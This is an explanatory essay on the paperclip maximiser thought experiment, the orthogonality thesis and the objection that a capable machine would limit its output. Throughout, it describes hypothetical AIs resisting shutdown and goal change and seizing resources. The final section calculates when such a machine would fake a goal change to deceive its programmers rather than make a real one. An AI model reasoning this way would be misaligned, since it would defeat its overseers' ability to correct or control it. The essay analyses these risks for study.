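# Would a paperclip-making machine limit itself? The consumption objection, the orthogonality thesis and the realism of narrow goal maximisation

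## The thought experiment and the ideas behind it

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. In the usual telling, it is far more capable than any human and turns first the Earth and then much of space into paperclips and the factories that make them. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the story for more than twenty years to argue about what a very intelligent machine might do, and about whether intelligence would by itself bring good sense about what is worth doing. A common first reaction, the consumption objection, is that the machine cannot be so clever, because nobody needs that many paperclips and a really capable manufacturer would notice this, cut its output and make something that people want to buy. The strength of this objection depends on details that most retellings leave out.

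### Where the story comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, used the example in an academic paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). The paper is about superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, since it was good at only one thing. Bostrom thought people misunderstand such systems mainly because they picture them as very clever humans. He wrote that a superintelligence might have no final goal except to serve humanity, and feel no urge to liberate itself. It might equally have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to alter that goal.

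The resistance follows from an argument that Bostrom gives a little later to reassure readers that a machine that starts out friendly has reason to stay friendly. An agent judges its options by the goals it has now, and replacing a goal usually makes that goal less likely to be achieved. Someone who really cares about you, for example, does not want to become someone who would hurt you. The same reasoning gives a machine that starts out with the goal of making paperclips a reason to keep that goal.

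Bostrom returns to the example when he discusses risks. A well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine might transform the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He also describes two other ways that things could go wrong: the builders might make a machine that serves only themselves, or they might create a future that seems desirable now but lacks things essential to human flourishing. He presents all three as possibilities rather than predictions. The paper ends by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could help against other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

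Bostrom retold the story in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), this time setting it in a factory. An AI that manages production is given the final goal of maximising paperclip output, and it converts the Earth and then large chunks of the observable universe into paperclips. The moral is still that great capability does not guarantee a sensible goal, but in this version the machine works for someone, and the factory setting suggests that the paperclips have buyers.

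Neither version gives the steps in between. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, fills in some of them, and an earlier draft of the entry, *Paperclip Maximizer*, starts further back. With roughly human abilities, the machine might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start to manufacture them. It would also try to improve its own intelligence, because a more intelligent machine gets more paperclips. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and at some point the machine has technology that no human opponent can match. The wiki adds that the story does not strictly need this runaway growth. In a heavily automated society, a machine of more modest general ability might take over through some narrow trick.

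Paperclips have no special role in the thought experiment. According to the Alignment Forum entry, the example uses them because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because making paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, carries no emotional charge. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same point with the examples of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi.

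It is not certain who thought of the example first. On 11 March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, sent a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in future technology, describing a hostile AI devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom's paper appeared the same year in a volume of conference proceedings, and its citation gives no month. Editors of the Alignment Forum page have changed the attribution twice, from Bostrom to conversations between the two men around 2003, and then to Yudkowsky's message. Bostrom's paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works on other points, so Bostrom was certainly reading Yudkowsky, which makes a shared origin plausible.

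### Two readings

People who tell the story can mean different things by it. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a man called John, who asks a superintelligent AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. She drains his bank account, trades Bitcoin to raise more money, opens factories, melts down the Eiffel Tower and kills everyone who might switch her off. The fault here lies in John's request, because he asked for as many as possible but did not mean it. AI researchers call this kind of failure, in which the goal people specify is not the one they had in mind, outer misalignment.

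Now suppose that Mary makes huge numbers of paperclips whether John asks for ten paperclips or a holiday in Bali. Careful wording would not have helped John, because Mary's goal came from some quirk of her design and training data, not from his request. Researchers call it inner misalignment when developers aim for one goal and the training process leaves the system with another.

Yudkowsky says he intended the second story. In it, the developers may be trying to teach the system something as modest as obeying orders safely, and for a long time they seem to succeed. But they are adjusting a very large network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it, and many different goals are compatible with good scores. The system's eventual goal develops from whatever the training happened to reward. When a far more powerful system then searches for the arrangement of matter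 that best satisfies this goal, the answer might happen to be a tiny molecular structure shaped roughly like a paperclip. Yudkowsky has called the factory version a distortion, and the newer name "squiggle maximiser" is meant to stop people from imagining a factory.

His account of the original intention may well be right, but the early texts do little to confirm it. The passage people quote from his 2003 message describes pure computational intelligence attached to a goal that looks stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral outlook. It doesn't mention training. Bostrom's "big mistake" in the goal system could be a badly worded instruction or a training process that went wrong, while his 2014 factory is plainly the same kind of case as John's careless request. The early versions share a more limited claim, that great intelligence and a worthless goal can occur together.

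The choice of reading matters for the consumption objection. A factory owner wants paperclips for some purpose, presumably to sell them, and it is natural to say a clever manager would understand that purpose. But nobody asked for the squiggles, so there is no market for the machine to saturate and no owner whose real wishes it has misread. Anyone who raises the objection here has to find fault with the goal itself.

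### Goals, plans and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Most people want money instrumentally, and a paperclip maximiser would too if it could use money to buy wire. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. People usually want to survive for its own sake, while the maximiser wants to survive because there will be more paperclips if it is still around to make them.

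To say exactly what "as many as possible" means, theorists use a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, which Yudkowsky and others edited, gives one that multiplies the number of paperclips by the seconds each one lasts and adds this up over the lifetime of the universe. Under this rule, 500,000 paperclips that last thirty years score higher than a million that last ten, by fifteen million clip-years to ten million. The function is also linear, so the billionth paperclip adds as much as the first.

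Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so the agent needs expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a machine has to choose between two plans, and all paperclips last equally long, so it only has to count them. If it keeps its current factory running, it will certainly make one million. If it tears the factory down and tries an untested design, it has a 50% chance of making three million and a 50% chance of making none.

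- Keep the factory: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000
- Try the new design: (½ × 3,000,000) + (½ × 0) = 1,500,000

The machine tears down the factory. Many human managers would not, and a different utility function can describe their caution. If utility were the square root of the number of paperclips, each extra paperclip would add less than the one before. The safe plan would then score 1,000 and the gamble about 866, so the machine would keep the factory. Both utility functions rank more paperclips above fewer, and the decision changes only because they differ in how much each additional paperclip adds.

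Neither calculation includes customers. Sales would matter only as a means, for instance if the machine needed income to pay for steel. LessWrong's definition requires only that, among the actions whose consequences it has worked out, the machine always prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips, so it doesn't have to consider every possible plan. A goal of one million paperclips and no more would need a different function, and it is not obvious that such a limit would make the machine stop.

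The orthogonality thesis is one of two further claims that connect the example to real worries about AI. According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether some goals would be irrational in a richer sense.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom names five: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He holds that these would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, not that every agent would always pursue all of them.

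### What it would do, whether it could exist, whether anyone will build it

People debating the paperclip maximiser can easily confuse three questions: what a machine with this goal would do, whether such a machine is possible, and whether anyone is likely to build one, on purpose or by accident.

Predicting what the machine would do means taking its goal as given, however silly it seems, and working out which actions would lead to the most paperclips. The answer depends on circumstances as well as the goal, including the cost of materials, the strength of rivals and the chance of being shut down. For a weak machine among strong humans, the plan with the highest expected number of paperclips might be to run a quiet and profitable stationery business for years, rather than to start dismantling buildings for their metal straight away.

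Whether a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible is a question for the philosophy of mind and of motivation. If sufficient intelligence necessarily brought better goals, such a machine would be a contradiction, and there would be no point in asking how it would behave. The orthogonality thesis denies that intelligence necessarily has this effect. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

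How likely such a machine is depends on how developers make AI systems, what they want from them and what training does to them. It also depends on whether the question is about paperclips or the class of goals they stand for. The Alignment Forum entry calls the literal paperclip machine very unlikely, and Yudkowsky would say the same of any particular squiggle. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that a simple goal of this kind would be easier to build into a machine than a humanlike set of values. These views are consistent, because each particular goal can be very unlikely even if a machine is likely to end up with some goal of that kind. People disagree about whether advanced systems will end up with any single fixed goal at all, and thinking about paperclips cannot settle that question.

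The consumption objection can be an answer to any of the three questions. One version predicts that the machine would see the warehouses filling up and switch to staplers. Another holds that such a machine is impossible, because nothing so intelligent could care about anything so pointless. A third holds that such a machine is unlikely, because no company would build one that ignores its customers, and this could be right even if the other two are wrong.

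## The view that a capable machine would see the limits of demand and diversify

The consumption objection starts from the idea that a factory loses money if it fills its warehouses with unsold paperclips, and a machine more competent than any human manager would know this. People seem to raise the objection mostly in conversation and comment threads rather than defend it in papers. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore have published closely related arguments. Pinker argues that a machine pursuing paperclips and nothing else would be stupid, and Loosemore argues that no machine could be clever enough to be unstoppable and still act on an absurd reading of its instructions.

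### The argument step by step

In its strongest form the objection goes like this:

1. Production serves use. People make things so that somebody can use them.
2. Use is limited. An office has only so many loose papers, and after a certain point another box of clips is clutter.
3. A highly capable system would know both of these things.
4. So it would cut its output of paperclips and make other things that people can use.

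People would take only so many paperclips even if they were free. A superintelligence could hardly miss this, since ordinary shopkeepers learn it quickly. Defenders of the thought experiment therefore have to accept that the machine understands demand.

The claim that production serves use can mean two things. If it describes why people make things, it is true or nearly true, but we can't infer the machine's goal from people's reasons for making paperclips. If it covers every possible maker, including the machine, the conclusion follows, but only because the objector has assumed that the machine's final goal is for people to use its products. In the thought experiment, its final goal is for paperclips to exist. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the machine wants its products to be useful, or wants something else, such as money, that it can get only by making things people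 want.

Readers can easily supply this premise without noticing, because popular versions of the story take place in a company. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, an essay on Richard Hanania's website, executives tell a machine to maximise the number of paperclips, hoping it will find the inefficiencies in a business that makes a million a year. Readers know what the executives wanted and expect a clever machine to want it too.

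In CFA Institute's *On Paper Clips and Shareholder Value* (2020), the factory's owners raise the consumption objection. The machine learns to order its own raw materials and buy its own equipment, and it becomes so efficient that it produces far too many clips. When the owners notice and try to shut it down, it prevents them, and it later starts killing people because they compete with it for energy and materials. Everyone in this version understands the limits of demand, but only the owners treat the surplus as a reason to stop.

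### A small market for paperclips

A numerical example shows how much depends on the goal. Suppose a machine runs a country's only paperclip company. The price it can charge, in cents, is 10 minus the number of clips it sells each day, in millions. If it sells 1 million a day, it can charge 9 cents each, but to sell 10 million a day, the price would have to be zero. Each clip costs 2 cents to make.

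Suppose first that the machine's final goal is profit. If it sells *q* million clips a day, each sells for 10 − *q* cents and costs 2 cents to make, so its daily profit in millions of cents is (8 − *q*) × *q*. This is largest when *q* is 4, where the machine sells 4 million clips at 6 cents and makes a profit of $160,000. A fifth million would add $10,000 in revenue but cost $20,000 to make. If there is a market for staples with the same prices and costs, the machine can double its profit to $320,000 by entering it. The machine therefore limits its output of paperclips and diversifies, as the objection predicts.

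If the goal is instead to make as many paperclips as possible and everything else stays the same, the machine still knows just as much about its customers. But a clip now counts equally whether it is in an office or in a warehouse, so customers matter only because they pay. The machine therefore sells the number of clips that brings in the most money, which is 5 million at 5 cents each, or $250,000. It spends all of this on making clips, and at 2 cents each it can afford 12.5 million. It sells 5 million and keeps the other 7.5 million. Selling 4 million or 6 million would bring in only $240,000, enough to make 12 million clips.

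This machine understands the limits of demand. If it put all its clips on sale, the price would fall to zero and it couldn't buy the next day's steel, so it keeps its stockpile off the market. But it doesn't treat the shortage of customers as a reason to make fewer clips.

It also has a reason to make staples, though it doesn't value them for their own sake. The staple business earns $160,000 a day, which the machine spends on another 8 million paperclips, raising its total to 20.5 million.

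| Final goal | Products | Clips sold per day | Clips made per day | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Clips | 4 million | 4 million | $160,000 |
| Profit | Clips and staples | 4 million | 4 million | $320,000 |
| Paperclips | Clips | 5 million | 12.5 million | $0 |
| Paperclips | Clips and staples | 5 million | 20.5 million | $0 |

The objection predicts that the machine would cut its output and make other things. The profit maximiser does both. The clip maximiser makes other things in order to increase its output of clips, so diversification is not evidence that a machine has stopped maximising clips.

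The example may overstate the difference between the two machines, because it has the clip maximiser spend its revenue every day, which is a poor plan for an agent that can wait. If the machine's investments double in value every ten years, $160,000 buys 8 million clips today or 16 million in ten years. The website Arbital defines the maximiser as counting paperclips over the lifetime of the universe, so a delay of ten years makes almost no difference. As long as good investments remained, the clip maximiser would do best to sell 4 million clips, make staples and reinvest the profit. To an outsider, it would look like a well-run company that had learned not to flood the market.

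Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, extends this idea well beyond a single company. In *Let's make paperclips!*, he writes that a world committed to making paperclips would need huge quantities of steel, better ways to extract raw materials, a great deal of energy and missions to other planets. It would therefore have science and engineering on a vast scale, and perhaps play and art, if creative thought depends on them. The art is speculative, but the mining and engineering are more likely because making a lot of paperclips requires them.

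Arun also describes a way the clip-making might end. If no central authority enforced the goal, machines that devoted a little less to paperclips and a little more to copying themselves would gradually outnumber the rest, and paperclip production might survive only as a useless habit. The machines' goals would change over many generations, without any machine having to notice that paperclips are useless. A maximiser that foresaw this process would have reason to prevent it.

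The market example also assumes that the machine must pay for its steel. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, the machine is more ingenious than any person and takes resources from all other activities. Such a machine would not need revenue, so it could give up its customers and close the staple business. Whether taking steel is easier than buying it depends on how well other people can protect their property, not on how many paperclips they want.

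### Pinker's charge of artificial stupidity

In a passage in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker describes a system that pursues paperclips while oblivious to every other goal, such as not turning human beings into paperclips, and calls it "artificially stupid". His objection doesn't depend on customers. He gives his reasons at more length in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*.

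There he calls the scenario self-refuting. It requires people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also requires a machine that can work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains but still causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker thinks intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means in context. He says a robot responds to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy. In his view, engineers could not build a superintelligence and forget to include either ability.

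This is a good reply to some versions of the story. In *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, for example, Mary takes John's careless order literally. CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a press account, reports that Bostrom warned of a powerful, nonhuman agent that "lacks common sense". Yet a machine that can outwit governments has to understand people extremely well, so it would be strange if it misunderstood its owner's order.

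A paperclip maximiser does not have to misunderstand anything or be bad at balancing goals, though. By hypothesis, it is very good at deciding whether to spend money on steel or on better machinery, and whether to act now or wait until its rivals are weaker. It has no second final goal to weigh against paperclips, and Pinker would have to show that this is a lack of intelligence.

Pinker's own account of intelligence makes that difficult. Earlier in the same article he defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal and adds that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". He reasonably uses this point against people who assume that a very clever machine would want to dominate us. But if intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate people, it is hard to see why it should bring a desire to spare them. Pinker repeats both claims a year later in *Tech Prophecy and the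 Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, again without trying to reconcile them. The LessWrong wiki entry on the paperclip maximiser answers the charge of stupidity in a way that fits his definition. A human who turned the world into paperclips would be stupid, because doing so would destroy the life, love and variety that humans want, but the machine has no such goals to neglect.

Pinker has a better argument about the people who would build the machine. He makes it in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published in January 2019 under the title *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now*. Pinker accepts that a system designed only to make paperclips "might wreak havoc", but says this is why nobody would ever build one, and points out that even his food processor has a safety guard. His optimism therefore depends on the claim that the machine will never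 exist.

*Tech Prophecy* supports this claim with the history of safety. Death rates from accidents in industry, transport and the home have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, devices and design changes. This is evidence that societies do not simply hand control to untested machines. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, since people learned those lessons from very many accidents that left most of society intact. It also fits best with a goal that somebody chooses, whereas on Yudkowsky's reading of the story the machine's goal develops during training without anyone choosing it.

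### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses two similar stories. In one, people program a machine to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In the other, a machine that learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Loosemore thinks both stories contradict themselves, because the machine is supposed to be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and yet believes that benevolence might mean doing something to people violently against their will. He says most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the drip.

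He quotes an earlier exchange in which Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, similarly objected to Yudkowsky that the second machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet cannot tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky replied that people who say this are imagining a ghost in the machine, a mind that looks over its own code and may decide to do what the programmer obviously meant. The machine has no such separate mind, and its decisions come from the code, including any mistakes the programmer made in it.

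Loosemore answers that no ghost is necessary, because programmers could add code that checks the machine's plans against their stated intentions. Yudkowsky had considered this and thought it an extremely good idea, but he worried that a machine with the goal of maximising its programmers' satisfaction might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with them before it acts would rewire their brains before asking. In a longer version of the essay from 2015, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he answers that Yudkowsky has tacitly assumed the machine ranks efficiency above everything else, and that a designer could easily rank it much lower.

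Loosemore is right that the design matters here. A goal of making the programmers as satisfied as possible gives the machine a reason to tamper with their brains, while a rule against acting without their permission does not. The programmers would still have to define what counts as permission. They might agree to a plan because the machine deceived them or left out the worst part. A machine whose only other goal was making paperclips would have good reason to look for such gaps. Closing them is an engineering problem, and the machine's intelligence does not guarantee that the programmers can solve it.

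Loosemore thinks the catastrophic stories assume that a machine will treat its own conclusions as beyond question. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and his main argument is against it. A superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts fit the world imperfectly, that its probability estimates may be wrong, and that new information can overturn its beliefs. It would also know that it often has to cut a search short and that its builders may still be revising how it reasons. If the programmers tell it that the dopamine plan results from a design error, a machine that knows how fallible it is should take them seriously. Loosemore says the story works only if the machine replies "I don't care". He expects that a real machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

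If the owner of a paperclip factory tells the machine that it has made a mistake, the owner could mean one of three things. The machine may have overestimated how many clips it could sell, in which case it will correct its forecast and set better prices. It may have misunderstood what the owner meant by "as many as possible", and it can correct that belief too. Or the owner may mean that somebody gave it the wrong goal. The machine can agree that this happened and still go on making paperclips, because that fact doesn't change how many paperclips any of its plans will produce. It could say "I don't care" without believing itself infallible. It would also judge any proposal to redesign itself by how many paperclips the new design would make.

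Loosemore's argument does work when the goal refers to something the machine can be wrong about. If the nanny's final goal is benevolence in the ordinary sense, then screams of protest are strong evidence that the drip is not benevolent, and ignoring them would be irrational. If its final goal is a high level of dopamine, which the programmers hoped would go along with benevolence, the protests are not evidence about dopamine levels. Loosemore describes the nanny in the first way, but the people he criticises mostly worry about machines of the second kind.

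He also thinks such machines are unrealistic because of the design the stories assume, with explicit goal statements and a number for the value of each outcome. He says nobody has built a system of this type with anything near human-level general intelligence. The general intelligences we know about are human beings, and on his account they work by satisfying many weak constraints at once. This is evidence about which machines people are likely to build, but it does not show that the explicit-goal design is incoherent.

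### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

Pinker and Loosemore both infer what a machine would do from what it would understand, but understanding alone is not enough to support that inference. A machine that knows what its owner meant has an accurate belief about it, but the machine cares what its owner meant only if that belief affects which outcomes it prefers for their own sake. A confidence trickster is dangerous because he understands his victim's hopes very well. The clip maximiser in the market example likewise knows exactly what its customers will pay, and it uses that knowledge to fill a warehouse with clips.

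People also understand purposes without adopting them. Biologists know that humans have a sex drive because it led their ancestors to have children, yet biologists use contraception. Knowing where the desire came from has not given them the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, and few people would call this an error of reasoning. Similarly, a machine might know that it makes paperclips because somebody once wanted to sell them, without adopting the goal of selling them.

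*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a post on LessWrong, denies that intelligence and goals can be so independent. It argues that a maximiser could never ask "why am I doing this?", and that a mind unable to doubt its own goal lacks something essential to general intelligence. Because ideas are connected, it adds, a blind spot about goals would spread and make the machine worse at other kinds of thinking. In the comments, the author predicts that an army of robots with such limits would generally lose to an army of truly intelligent ones. Other commenters reply that an AI which wants things that are bad for humans "is not making an intellectual mistake", and that a statement can be objectively true without anyone having to care about it. One asks whether the problem with psychopaths is really that they aren't smart enough to know that people dislike pain.

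The worry about blind spots is reasonable for a design that blocks certain thoughts, but the maximiser doesn't need to block any. It could read all of moral philosophy and write an excellent essay on the pointlessness of paperclips. It could also correctly explain that it makes paperclips because its programming or training gave it that goal, but nothing in this explanation would make a different plan produce more paperclips. The objection therefore depends on the claim that understanding an ethical argument well enough changes what one wants, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

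AI models can already recognise the ordinary commercial meaning of an instruction to make paperclips. The website Hard Prompts asked eight of them to play an AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible and to list their first ten actions. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused the role and interpreted the goal as meeting customer demand profitably and safely, much as someone who raises the consumption objection would. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described taking over supply chains and then converting the planet's resources. The test was informal, its write-up was anonymous, and role-play is poor evidence of how either model would run a factory. But Gemini very probably knew what paperclip companies are for, since its answer included a fictional one called Global Fasteners Solutions.

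### The goals for which the objection holds

The objection is correct about a machine that maximises profit, but its goal is not to be useful. In the market example it stops at 4 million clips a day, although customers would pay more than the 2-cent cost for almost another 4 million. It is also as single-minded as the clip maximiser. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, summarises an essay in which the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares imagined superintelligent AI with modern capitalism. Both pursue one goal relentlessly, paperclips or money, and ignore most of what humans value. If having a single goal made a machine stupid, as Pinker suggests, the sensible manager in the consumption objection would be stupid too.

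A machine whose goal was to be useful would choose a different output. If what people will pay is a fair measure of how useful a clip is to them, it would make 8 million a day and sell them at 2 cents, for no profit, because any further clip would be worth less to its buyer than it cost to make. It would then put any remaining resources into other things that people need, which might be nothing like staples. The premise that production serves use is true of this machine, so the objection holds in full.

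Restraint is a safer prediction than diversification for a machine that wanted to do what its owner intended. The executives on Hanania's website wanted a more efficient paperclip business. A machine that cared about this would look for waste in the factory and ask them before making very large changes. It might never make staples if they did not want to enter that market.

None of this applies to a machine whose final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Weak demand reduces its sales income, and so the number of clips it can afford to make. If it finds another way to pay for steel, or no longer has to pay, the lack of buyers gives it no reason to stop.

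## The view that intelligence does not choose the goal

Someone can accept that a paperclip maximiser would ignore weak demand and still deny that a highly intelligent machine could be one. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that its goal was worthless and replace it with a better one. The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. If the thesis is false, a superintelligence might give up the goal of making paperclips, but market conditions would not be the reason.

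### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom introduced the thesis in 2012. He pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, on which almost every point represents a possible agent. The exceptions include a very simple system with a very complicated goal, which it would not have the memory to hold, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception applies to a paperclip-making machine, since its goal is easy to store and greater intelligence helps to achieve it.

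The argument depends on Bostrom's narrow sense of intelligence, which does not include good judgement about what to want. He illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it. But the man could still be very good at arranging to have all his dental work on Tuesdays, and that would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

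An objector can define intelligence more richly, so that it requires some good sense about what to want. A paperclip maximiser would then not count as intelligent. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky and his co-editors reply that a definition can't make the machine less powerful. If it can surround a star with equipment to collect the star's energy, people have the same reasons to worry about it whatever they call it.

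Bostrom draws some support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A person who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn any number of facts about how pointless paperclips are without wanting to stop making them.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view, which many philosophers reject. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips might override them, or a machine might become extremely intelligent without forming them. Its design might also be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires. A critic would have to rule out all three possibilities to refute the thesis, so showing that Hume was wrong about people would not be enough.

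### A predictor and a chooser

Yudkowsky and his co-editors on Arbital give a more concrete argument. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan that would produce many.

A machine could do the same with two parts. A predictor estimates how many paperclips will exist if the machine follows a given plan, and a chooser searches for a plan with a high estimate and carries it out. The machine gets better at making paperclips as its predictions become more accurate and its search more thorough. If an engineer replaced the count of paperclips with a count of cured patients, the same two parts would search for plans that cure patients.

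Both parts deal only with questions of fact. The predictor needs information about what customers will pay, as in the market example, and it may need a great deal of information about what people think is right. But no part of the design evaluates whether paperclips are worth making. The machine therefore has no view about worth that anyone could correct, not even the view that a paperclip is worth more than a person.

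This construction supports both a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that an agent that effectively pursues paperclips is possible. The strong form adds that the agent needs no special defect or extra complexity, so it could be at least as good at making paperclips as an equally intelligent agent paid to make them.

Suppose a machine could stay devoted to paperclips only if some mechanism stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and this mechanism also made it worse at physics. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis would still be true, since the machine exists and makes paperclips, but the strong form would be false. The machine would probably lose to rivals with better goals.

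The orthogonality thesis doesn't cover goals that are hard for any agent to achieve. For example, no machine can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The thesis also doesn't apply to every design, because some designs can only pursue goals about their own sensory input, such as a reward signal.

A familiar argument for the thesis is that possible minds vary hugely and human minds occupy only a tiny corner of that space, so some other mind must want paperclips. Yudkowsky and his co-editors test this argument on minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. The space of possible minds is just as large in that case, yet we might expect minds with that belief to be crippled in other ways. The editors conclude that the size of the space would show a sceptic very little.

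The comparison fails because only false arithmetic makes a machine less capable. A machine with false arithmetic will order the wrong amount of steel, but one that wants paperclips can still do whatever helps it make them. For example, it can study electromagnetism without being curious, as long as it sees that the research will lead to better factories.

This case has a gap because nobody has built the machine. The fully specified designs that Yudkowsky and his co-editors cite accept any utility function, but as of early 2017 the best of them needed an impossible amount of computing time. Conceivably, the changes that make a design efficient enough to run would also limit the goals it could accept.

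Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, takes this possibility seriously. In the comments on the page, he calls 99% confidence in the thesis "clearly crazy" if it means that an agent with any goal could be almost perfectly efficient. He would call the thesis very likely if half the efficiency were enough. He also thinks human values are much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that fails. He suspects that only goals about a machine's own sensory data may remain stable in a very capable system. In that case we might get a machine devoted to a high reading on its paperclip counter, which would give little support to the hope that intelligence brings wisdom.

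### Judging a new goal by the old one

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a reason to think a paperclip maximiser would not outgrow its goal. He imagines that something has prompted the machine to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it has not yet changed its goal, its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips each would produce. Preserving ecosystems would produce fewer, so the machine keeps its goal.

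The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could have the plain paperclip goal, which was what Lindenfors doubted. Häggström later admits that his answer "has a bit of circularity to it".

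Goal preservation shows that if a machine evaluates everything by the number of paperclips, it won't reason its way to a different standard. This can't establish the thesis, which requires evidence that such a machine could exist. That evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the predictor and the chooser.

There are also exceptions. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

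- Other agents can see its goals and will treat it better if it has different ones.
- Other agents simply care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal costs more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

The last two hardly apply to the goal of making paperclips, which is short and contains nothing about the machine's character. Other agents are a more serious consideration.

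### When a maximiser would rewrite its goal

In Häggström's most extreme example, a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will make and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

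Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, tell a less violent story. A paperclip machine has raised itself to roughly human intelligence, which frightens its programmers. They would rather not switch it off, because it could make them rich and famous, so they ask what it can do to reassure them. It considers promising to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

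Some invented numbers show how this could be the best plan. Suppose the machine would make 100 billion paperclips if it kept its old goal and stayed on, 40 billion if it really changed its goal, and none if the programmers switched it off. They will switch it off if they know its goal is unchanged, and they have an 80% chance of detecting a pretence.

- Refuse to change: 0
- Pretend to change: 0.2 × 100 billion = 20 billion
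- Really change: 40 billion

The machine chooses its new goal by the standard of the old one. It used the same standard when it kept the old goal instead of switching to ecosystems. But this time its goal really changes, and afterwards it no longer wants to turn its programmers into paperclips, even if it becomes powerful enough to do so.

The result depends on how good the machine is at deception. If it could reduce the chance of discovery below 60%, pretending would produce more paperclips than changing. A more intelligent machine might therefore keep the worthless goal where a less intelligent one would change it, unless its inspectors have improved as well.

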